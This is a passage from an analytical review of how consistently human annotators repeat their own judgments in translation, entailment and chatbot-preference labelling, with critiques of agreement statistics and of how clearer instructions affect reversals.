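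When they judged the same samples again, both raters were consistent in their star ratings, with a kappa of 0.72 for the Italian rater and 0.80 for the German one. The tags they chose overlapped by only about half (0.53 and 0.56, where 1 means identical sets). Among individual tags, kappa was 0.66 to 0.74 for English-sounding wording but 0.04 for gaps in context. These tag figures are very uncertain because each rater repeated only 10 groups of three descriptions from each of three sources, and some tags were rare. The star ratings may also have been consistent partly because the comparisons were easy. The German rater gave human scripts 4.1 stars on average and the AI scripts 2.0 and 2.4. Each language had only one rater, so the share of disagreement between raters that comes from their own inconsistency can't be calculated.

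An exact-match rate can also make a rater look less consistent than they are. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven causal functions, then repeat the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places both times, but the labels differed in every myth. The two readings followed much the same sequence of functions, offset by one step. A segment-by-segment comparison counts such a shift as a series of reversals, even though the expert's overall reading of the story had changed little.

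### VariErr: reviewing one's own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from valid disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 textual entailment items, again chosen from data with known disagreement. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer endorses any explanation for it.

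In one example, a sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints. One annotator marked "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" as following from it and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." On review, all four annotators, including the one who wrote this explanation, rejected it.

Annotators endorsed 88.6% of their own explanations. The rate was 94% for "neutral" labels, 84% for "entailment" and 82% for "contradiction". Even so, 188 of the 500 items (38%) contained at least one label that its author no longer supported.

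The 88.6% measures how often annotators approved their own earlier answers, so it is not a self-agreement rate. Approving an earlier answer is easier than producing it again, as with the translators who reviewed their own error marks. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, crowdworkers who labelled entailment items afresh gave the same label only 72.6% of the time. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the annotators differed too. Three of the four VariErr annotators were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was one of the researchers.

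Removing labels that annotators had given but rejected on review raised between-rater alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement came from labels they would not defend. It is harder to establish how much of it was instability, because the annotators read each other's explanations before deciding whether to keep a label. An annotator who dropped a label may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by a colleague.

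### A measurement model fitted to VariErr

Chew and colleagues tested their three-part model of labelling error on VariErr. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and estimated how much the error rate varied with the item, the annotator and situational noise (fluctuation within the same person).

| Component | Variance | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 80% |
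| Annotator | 0.09 | 13% |
| "Trial" (situational noise) | 0.05 | 7% |

The 7% share for situational noise does not contradict the 77% from the relabelling experiment, because its two "trials" are a single judgment by the annotator, scored twice. VariErr contains only one round of labelling, so Chew and colleagues scored each label under two definitions of error. Under the first, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus. The second also considers whether the annotator later endorsed the explanation, and counts a label that differs from the consensus as correct if the annotator rejected the explanation. The trial term therefore measures how far the error rate depends on the definition.

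Real repeats would not have fixed this, because the model uses the same trial adjustment for every annotator. That adjustment could reflect an increase in errors by all the annotators in the second round. But if one annotator switched from right to wrong on some items and from wrong to right on as many others, their error rate would stay the same, and the model would count the reversals as unexplained randomness, which the table leaves out.

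Chew and colleagues also fitted a model that counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. The variance between annotators was large (1.41) and the variance between items was close to zero, so some people rejected their own labels much more often than others. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. The researchers took this as a sign that people regard their own interpretation of an ambiguous item as coherent. But they classified an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label, so some of the association follows from the definition, because every rejection made an item less likely to count as ambiguous.

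In a third model, some annotators approved certain other annotators' explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of shared interpretations. But four of the 16 combinations of writer and judge were annotators judging their own explanations, so a tendency to approve one's own work would contribute to the same pattern.

Chew and colleagues conclude from the three models together that disagreement in VariErr mostly reflects stable differences between annotators. The data show that some annotators are stricter than others, but without a second set of labels we cannot tell how often an annotator would have chosen differently on a second pass. Chew and colleagues recommend that future labelling projects collect repeated judgments. The 66% from 16 crowdworkers and 50 items is therefore the only direct estimate here of the floor's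 share of disagreement in textual entailment.

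## Repeat judgments of chatbot responses

Many projects have measured how often raters agree with each other when choosing between chatbot responses, but few have asked the same rater to make the same choice twice. This makes it harder to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency, which repeat studies have roughly measured for translations and text labels.

### Agreement between raters

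The recent figures come from very different tasks. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared AI agents' responses in situations involving private information. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare research reports of similarly high quality, because a model learns little from an obvious choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 720 pairs of chatbot responses to people on a graduate computer science course and deliberately left "quality" undefined. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) the better of two research ideas. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three members of the project team judged 450 pairs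 of responses and could also declare a tie or say that both had failed.

| Source | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyAlign* | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 59% | 0.40 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | – |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44.0% | – |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | – | 0.14 |

Ties account for some of the spread in agreement rates. When two people compared the same research ideas, they gave the same answer 44% of the time and chose opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one person had a preference and the other called it a tie. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether raters could call a tie.

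Data cleaning matters even more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, far above anything in the table. They collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement. The actual scale had six levels, which weakens the effect, but 0.890 still measures agreement only among the judgments that were kept.

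Older datasets fall in the same range. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Annotators for *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) agreed about 70% of the time. That paper uses the term "intra-annotator disagreement", although the figure compares different people, so anyone looking for self-agreement rates should check who was compared with whom.

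### The same raters in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to measuring self-agreement. Their annotators chose between two responses and, at a different time, rated each one separately from 1 to 5. If the higher rating counts as a preference and equal ratings count as no preference, each person judged the same pair twice.

An annotator's two judgments matched 60% of the time and pointed to opposite responses 12% of the time. Different people matched on 59% of direct choices and on 54% of the preferences derived from ratings. The decomposition applies to one rater using two formats just as it does to two raters, so the 40% mismatch is an upper limit on average self-disagreement within a format. Disagreement between people averaged 43.5%, so the floor set by self-disagreement is at most about 92% of that. The actual share could be far lower, because an annotator may have valued the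 responses differently in the two formats.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, agreement across formats (kappa 0.50) was higher than agreement between people within a format (0.38 and 0.40). They write that agreement across formats was weaker, but this was true only after they removed the pairs on which people disagreed most, which raises agreement between people by construction.

They also found that the pairs people disagreed on in one format were seldom the ones they disagreed on in the other (a correlation of 0.2), and concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. But only two people judged each pair, and nobody repeated a format. If annotators' judgments were unstable, they would have disagreed on different pairs the second time even in the same format.

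The similarity ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected allow a cleaner comparison. Annotators differed from each other by more than one point on 16% to 22% of ratings, depending on the type of similarity, but none changed their own rating by more than one point when they repeated it. Most of the large disagreements therefore look stable, unless annotators remembered their earlier scores.

### The chatbot-memory study

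*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence on repeated choices. Each participant supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, along with personal facts and recent events. A model answered each question twice, once with access to relevant facts and once without, and the participant chose the answer they would rather receive. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

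| First choice | Same response preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants initially preferred one response in all 75 comparisons, but on the repeat they could answer "about the same". The published figures count these ties as failures to choose the same side and don't separate them from true reversals, so the reversal rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%. Participants declared ties in 18% of the study's main judgments. If they did so equally often on the repeats, about 14 of the 24 mismatches were ties and 10 were reversals, for a reversal rate of about 14%. Ties were probably rarer on pairs where the participant had already expressed a preference, so the true rate is likely to be higher.

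The study is too small to confirm that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though it makes sense that they would be. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, even before accounting for the data coming from only ten people. The researchers still used this result to justify testing their reward model only on "much better" judgments.

The pairs were also unusual because the researchers selected, from 100 candidate questions per person, the 15 for which the personal facts changed the answer most. Choices between such different answers may be easier to repeat than choices between near-identical ones.

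Each participant judged answers written for them personally, in response to their own questions, so there is no between-rater figure to compare with the 68%. A figure from another project cannot be substituted. If ties count as changes, these participants disagreed with themselves on 32% of comparisons, whereas two *PrivacyAlign* annotators disagreed with each other on only 22%. If labels are independent, raters on average disagree with themselves no more often than with each other, so the *PrivacyAlign* annotators must have been more self-consistent than these participants. The 68% is also well below the more than 90% found in PARIKSHA, where the task, the options and the delay all differed, so a team needs to measure its own rate.

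*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also compares the model's accuracy of 72.8% with the 73.9% self-agreement on strong preferences, which suggests that the model has nearly reached the limit. The limit may be much higher. Suppose, ignoring ties, that a user favours one response in each pair and would pick it about 85% of the time. Two of the user's choices on the same pair would match about 74% of the time, but a model that always picked the favoured response would be right 85% of the time. A model could achieve at most 74% only if the user chose at random on about half the pairs and always made the same choice on the rest.

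Lv and colleagues similarly treat their 71.4% agreement between experts as a ceiling. But their model has to match a majority vote, which is more consistent than any one expert. If every expert favoured the same report 83% of the time, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, while a model that always chose that report would match a three-person majority 92% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, for example, an AI judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, even though two humans agreed on only 56%.

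### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unplanned repeat judgments in two datasets from other researchers, PRISM and PluriHarms. Raters in both gave scores from roughly 0 to 100 instead of choosing between two responses. In PRISM they scored a chatbot's responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a user's request would be.

To find near-duplicates, the researchers converted every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where identical prompts have a similarity of 1. Two prompts scored by the same person counted as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the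 shifts in a person's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The paper reports two different inconsistency rates for PRISM at the same similarity threshold. One is 19.9%, and the other, in the appendix, is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The appendix rate is close to the median annotator's, while the 19.9% is far below it, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

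Neither rate measures self-agreement, because matching prompts can have different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to the same message, so a participant who gave a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 was not being inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 65 pairs to 44 in which the same model had also written both responses. Scores within these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They assessed each case for its type of content, the quality of the response, how extreme the scores were, whether criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it, and then sorted the cases into four categories.

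| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the response or the task | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
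| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how often people score identical exchanges inconsistently. Forty-four inconsistencies would be a rate of 88% if people had scored 50 exchanges twice, but 4.4% if they had scored 1,000. The cases also overlap, since the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 forms three pairs.

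The researchers assigned the categories by judging the content, since nobody asked the participants why their scores had changed. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it largely follows from their earlier decision that small talk gives people no plausible basis for a preference.

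Participants may also have good reasons to score the same greeting differently. Someone who sees several responses together might give "Hi there!" 100 beside poor alternatives and 10 beside better ones. A polite closing line might get a lower score after an unhelpful conversation.

The cases offer little support for the paper's broader argument that missing preferences matter most for judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or facts. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the fourth as genuine.

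### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The 673 PluriHarms score pairs come from about 100 people scoring the same seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged that three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In each of the other four, the researcher judged one request more harmful, so a large difference in score can be correct. The total of 240 inconsistencies includes 106 cases in which the person scored the request the researcher judged more harmful at least 15 points higher.

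On the three equivalent pairs, which are more informative, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

| Equivalent pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
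| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large differences to wording. But nobody scored the same wording twice, so some people might have changed their scores just as much without any rewording. Isolating the effect of rewording, like that of swapping responses, requires some unchanged repeats. Rewording doesn't always make judgments unstable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), skilled annotators scored answers under differently worded instructions, and the kappa was 0.80.

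### The flipped harm labels

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by more than 13 points. To measure consistency, the researchers had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A person can get a high ratio, and so count as inconsistent, without contradicting an earlier answer.

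Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. Rater 1 scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and Rater 2 scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Both would give the same scores next week. But if the two raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, Rater 2 will have a much higher inconsistency ratio, only because Rater 2 distinguishes more between mild and severe requests.

This also weakens the finding that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency ratio and average harm score. If someone scores most of the harmful requests near 100, their scores can't vary much within a theme, so a high average and a low ratio will tend to occur together even if every rater is perfectly stable.

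The two headline numbers, 13.2 points and 18.6%, are also too high. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of that gap. For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and only from the less consistent half, for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of labels. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some labels too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

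### Whether some labels express no preference

The idea that people answer without having an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some policy questions changed almost at random between interviews. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels similarly contain no information about what the rater values. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that a rater who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning from. They want to separate these cases from the uninformative labels.

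In Wu's study, fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This shows how easily people can justify a choice they did not make. It doesn't rule out that they had a preference, because they saw only one response on that page and never chose again, and some explanations still matched the response they had originally picked.

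One reply is that a richer statistical model could handle all of this, for example by giving each annotator and each item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different treatment, and that the errors lean towards permissiveness. The claim about permissiveness is weak because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. It is reasonable to say that the categories need different treatment, but repeat choices cannot sort labels into them. A rater with no preference and a rater who finds two responses equally good will both choose A about half the time, and a model that assigns the responses equal scores already describes both. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour.

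Averaging over many labels removes inconsistencies that differ from person to person, but keeps any effect of wording that people share. The equivalent requests in PluriHarms show both cases. For the app question, more than a fifth of people gave the two wordings scores over 30 points apart, yet the two averages differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor question, the averages over 91 people still differed by 15 points, because people tended to shift in the same direction.

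Wu's experiments with reward models suggest a similar distinction. Flipping a random 10% of training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the model had learned. But the second test reversed every label on those pairs, whereas unstable raters would at worst label them at random, reversing about half.

The simplest explanation for the inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Neither point rules out lapses, since someone can pass a check and still move the slider carelessly when rating a greeting. Boredom would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there!" at least as well as having no preference would.

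The chatbot-memory study is better evidence that inattention doesn't fully explain inconsistent answers. Its participants were choosing between answers to questions they had asked for their own purposes, and they still didn't choose the same side in about a third of repeats. This is a problem for proposals to use repeats as a test of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models such a test by assuming that a committed annotator rarely changes a label, while an inattentive one matches their earlier answer half the time. If attentive people also change their minds often on close pairs, a low score may reflect the pairs an annotator received rather than their effort.

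## Why raters reverse themselves, and what clearer instructions change

A rater may reverse a choice because the two responses are about equally good, because they overlooked something the first time, or because a different quality matters more to them the second time. The order of the responses and the length of the session can also change a choice. These causes produce different patterns in repeat data, and instructions can influence only some of the causes.

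### Near-ties

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the value a person perceives in an item varies over time, and that the person picks whichever of two items seems better at that moment. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of such models, notes that the same pair can therefore produce different choices on different occasions. The Bradley–Terry model gives almost the same probabilities as Thurstone's and is easier to calculate. The table combines the Bradley–Terry model with the earlier formula for self-disagreement, for a rater who values one response above the other by a given amount on average.

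| Gap in value | Chooses the better response | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains that the usual version of Thurstone's model uses a single noise term for both differences between people and changes within one person. A team therefore cannot measure these gaps from ordinary labels.

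When raters label the same pairs twice, near-ties appear as reversals that are equally common in both directions and cluster on pairs the rater first called "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found tentative signs of this clustering in its small repeat sample.

Letting raters declare a tie when two responses are equally good may not make their labels more consistent. Suppose a rater calls an exact tie "about the same" 40% of the time and chooses each response 30% of the time. The label then changes on 66% of repeats, compared with 50% when the rater has to choose, although the rater switches from one response to the other on only 18%. For an exact tie, the option makes labels change less often only if the rater uses it more than two-thirds of the time. Instructions can help by stating how large a difference must be to count as a preference.

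### Missed details

A rater may notice a factual error in a long response on Monday and miss it on Thursday. When translators reviewed their own error marks, they mostly added marks for errors they had missed and seldom removed any.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared how consistently professional translators marked errors when they saw one translation at a time and when they saw two side by side. When two translations of a sentence contained the same error, the researchers checked whether the annotator had marked it the same way in both.

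| Display | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Side by side | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| Side-by-side format, but the two translations on different screens | 46.9% | 63.5% |

An annotator who marks a shared error in only one translation will score the other as better for no good reason. Accordingly, annotators gave two translations equal scores in about 7% of cases when they saw them separately, but in 17% of cases for Chinese–English and 12% for English–German when they saw them together.

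Some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024, and the same three annotators judged each translation both times. About half of the gain also appears for translations shown on different screens, which the annotator could not compare directly. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the annotators' standards, but another year of experience and familiarity with the texts could have had the same effect.

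People who label chatbot preferences usually see both responses together already, but they could also mark errors. The study also had annotators choose the better of two translations without marking anything. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.238 for Chinese–English and 0.240 for English–German. When they marked errors in both translations, it was 0.251 and 0.359. The English–German improvement is substantial, but marking errors took about three times as long. The improvement also doesn't show that individual annotators became more consistent, because these alphas compare different people.

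If missed details cause many of a team's reversals, reversals should be more common on longer responses, and a rater's comments should mention a flaw only one of the two times they label the same pair. In both side-by-side formats, annotators agreed most on the shortest passages.

### Shifting weight on competing criteria

In the driving-test example, response A is more sympathetic and response B is more practical. Suppose each leads by 3 units of value on its own criterion. A rater who cares only about practicality sees a gap of 3 and reverses 9% of the time. Another rater gives practicality 70% of the weight on half of occasions and 30% on the other half. This rater sees a gap of 1.2, which favours B on some occasions and A on others, and reverses 50% of the time.

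From the labels alone, this pair looks like a near-tie, even though the responses are far apart on both criteria. To distinguish it from a real near-tie, a team can ask raters to score each criterion separately during the repeat study. If a rater gives the same separate scores twice but makes a different overall choice, the rater has weighted the criteria differently. Such a change in weighting may explain the inconsistent scores for the neutral answer about Kanye West, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

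A priority rule could greatly reduce reversals. If the instructions fixed the weight on practicality at 70%, the second rater's reversal rate would fall from 50% to 36%. If they put practicality first and used sympathy only to break ties, it would fall to 9%. But the label would then mean something different, because a rater who wanted sympathy would have to record a preference for the plan.

A badly designed rule can also raise the reversal rate. Suppose two responses are equally practical, but one scores 3 units higher on sympathy. A rater whose weights shift reverses their preference 32% of the time. If the instructions tell raters to ignore sympathy, the two responses tie and the rate rises to 50%.

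### Response order and neighbouring items

Comparing swapped with unswapped repeats shows the influence of response order, and people seem to have a slight lean. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, randomised the positions of four models' responses, and people still ranked responses towards the right of the screen first slightly more often than chance would predict. Because the positions were random, response quality can't explain this lean, though it might explain the similar one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Putting each response on each side equally often stops the lean from favouring one model, but it doesn't make any individual choice more stable.

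A rater's label may also depend on the items they have just seen. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they had perhaps begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. This should affect choices between two responses less, because a rater who becomes stricter or more lenient judges both responses that way.

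### Fatigue and drift

Random instability moves labels in both directions, whereas drift mostly moves them one way. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats and kept 61 and 67 of their labels. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is no sign of drift. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, but two changes are too few to show drift. This annotator's use of "annoying" also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. For this annotator, it would make more sense to look for drift after a break between batches than at the end of a session.

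Fatigue should make labels less reliable as a session goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images. For 18 of them (fewer than 1%), accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Others declined gradually and still passed the attention checks. Such large declines were rare, but naming the object in a picture is much easier than comparing two long responses.

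Over weeks, the decline can be larger. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa between the raters fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students worked faster, and two of them gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention.

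The strongest predictor of agreement was how close in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the delays to academic deadlines. However, the near-perfect agreement could also mean that students labelling at the same time talked to each other, which would have inflated agreement in the early batches. Nobody relabelled any tweets, so the fall in agreement could reflect students becoming less consistent with themselves, diverging from each other, or both.

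Breaks and shorter sessions should reduce fatigue. A team can limit drift by showing raters the same worked examples at the start of every batch. It can detect fatigue by comparing reversal rates early and late in sessions. It can detect drift by counting how many labels change in each direction.

### Distress as a possible cause of drift

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could push many raters' choices the same way. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the values a rater gives the two responses depend on the rater's state, including mood and attention.

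If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing A by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair whose labels would split 50–50 splits 53–47 instead, and the difference in reward scores moves by about 0.12. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the shift, because training makes responses with higher reward scores more likely.

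These numbers are illustrations, and the paper contains no data from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. They predict that raters' preference for validating responses will grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires companies' internal records. Their other four predictions concern the behaviour of trained models, which could have many other causes.

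The proposed pilot would compare successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether software can measure emotional style reliably. It cannot show whether human raters' distress affects their labels, because GPT-4o, rather than people, gave the preference ratings for new comparisons in Tulu 3's training.

A repeat study could test this more directly by having raters judge the same pairs once after neutral material and once after distressing material. The direction of the changes would reveal far more than the reversal rate. By the earlier formula for drift, a 15-point shift towards the validating response adds only about 2 points to the reversal rate that ordinary instability produces, but changes towards that response would outnumber changes away from it by 15 in every 100 repeats. If labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions,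 that would count against the hypothesis.

### Can instructions lower the floor?

One view is that clearer instructions can remove only stable differences between raters. A rater who judges a pair twice reads the same instructions both times, so the instructions cannot explain why the label changed. On this view, reversals come from shifts in attention and taste, which clearer instructions would not prevent.

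The opposing view is that vague criteria cause reversals. If "helpful" can mean sympathetic or practical, a rater has to choose a meaning for each pair and may choose a different one when they see the pair again. Consistent with this view, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend redesigning the question when people construct their preferences on the spot.

A vague word can make raters disagree with each other or with themselves. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean practical will differ consistently from raters who read it another way, while a rater who decides afresh each time may reverse their own labels. If vague criteria cause only stable differences between raters, clearer instructions should bring raters closer to each other without making any of them more self-consistent. If vague criteria also cause reversals, self-agreement should rise as well, mainly on pairs where the criteria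 conflict.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether clearer instructions make raters more consistent with themselves. The researchers revised the guidelines for Error Span Annotation, which scores each translation from 0 to 100. The old guidelines briefly described four points on the scale. The new ones describe five bands by how much meaning survives, how natural the text sounds and how much revision it needs. They also added a detailed tutorial and a colour-coded scale in steps of five. Professional translators scored English–Japanese translations under both versions, and one translation of each document appeared twice.

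| Average difference in score | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 15.9 | 13.4 | −2.5 (±1.1) |
| Same annotator, repeated translation | 5.9 | 5.5 | −0.4 (±1.0) |
| Stable part | 10.0 | 7.9 | −2.1 |

The margins are approximate 95% margins, converted from the paper's 99% intervals. The subtraction works for average differences because a 6-point gap between two scores amounts to six disagreements about yes-or-no questions such as "Is this score above 70?" The decomposition holds for each question, so it also holds for their sum.

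About 2.1 of the 2.5 points of improvement therefore came from the stable part, as the first view predicts. But the data do not rule out the second view. Disagreement between annotators fell by 16%, and a 16% fall in self-disagreement would be 0.9 points, which is within the margin. Zouhar and colleagues write that the new version lowered both kinds of disagreement, but only the fall in disagreement between annotators is larger than sampling error would explain.

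The repeats were a weak test of self-consistency. Annotators saw the repeated translation in the same campaign, among other translations of the same document, and could go back and edit earlier scores. If they recognised it and copied their first score, the measured self-disagreement would be too low and any improvement would look smaller. The instructions and the interface changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. Annotators spent 11% longer on each passage under the new version and marked 3.5 errors instead of 2.8, so closer reading may explain part of the gain.

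In a second, larger campaign, the researchers kept the new guidelines and varied how many translations appeared on each screen.

| Translations per screen | Difference between annotators | Difference within annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Annotators agreed with each other most when shown three translations, but they were no more consistent with themselves than when shown one. They were clearly less self-consistent when shown two. A team that tracked only agreement between annotators would have missed these differences in self-consistency.

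### When agreement between raters rises

Most studies of better guidelines report only agreement between raters. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), annotators classified careless arguments in reviews of research papers. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and then 0.52 as the researchers expanded the guidelines and added examples. It rose almost as much among annotators who had not helped write the guidelines. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds of guidelines.

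Such increases in agreement could come from smaller stable differences between raters, from fewer reversals, or from both. But if disagreement between raters falls below their old reversal rate, they must be reversing fewer labels, because their average reversal rate can't exceed the rate at which they disagree with each other. Suppose raters reverse 26% of their labels and disagree with each other on 33%. If rewritten instructions cut that disagreement to 20% on comparable pairs, the average reversal rate must now be 20% or less. To use this test, a team must have measured self-agreement before the rewrite.

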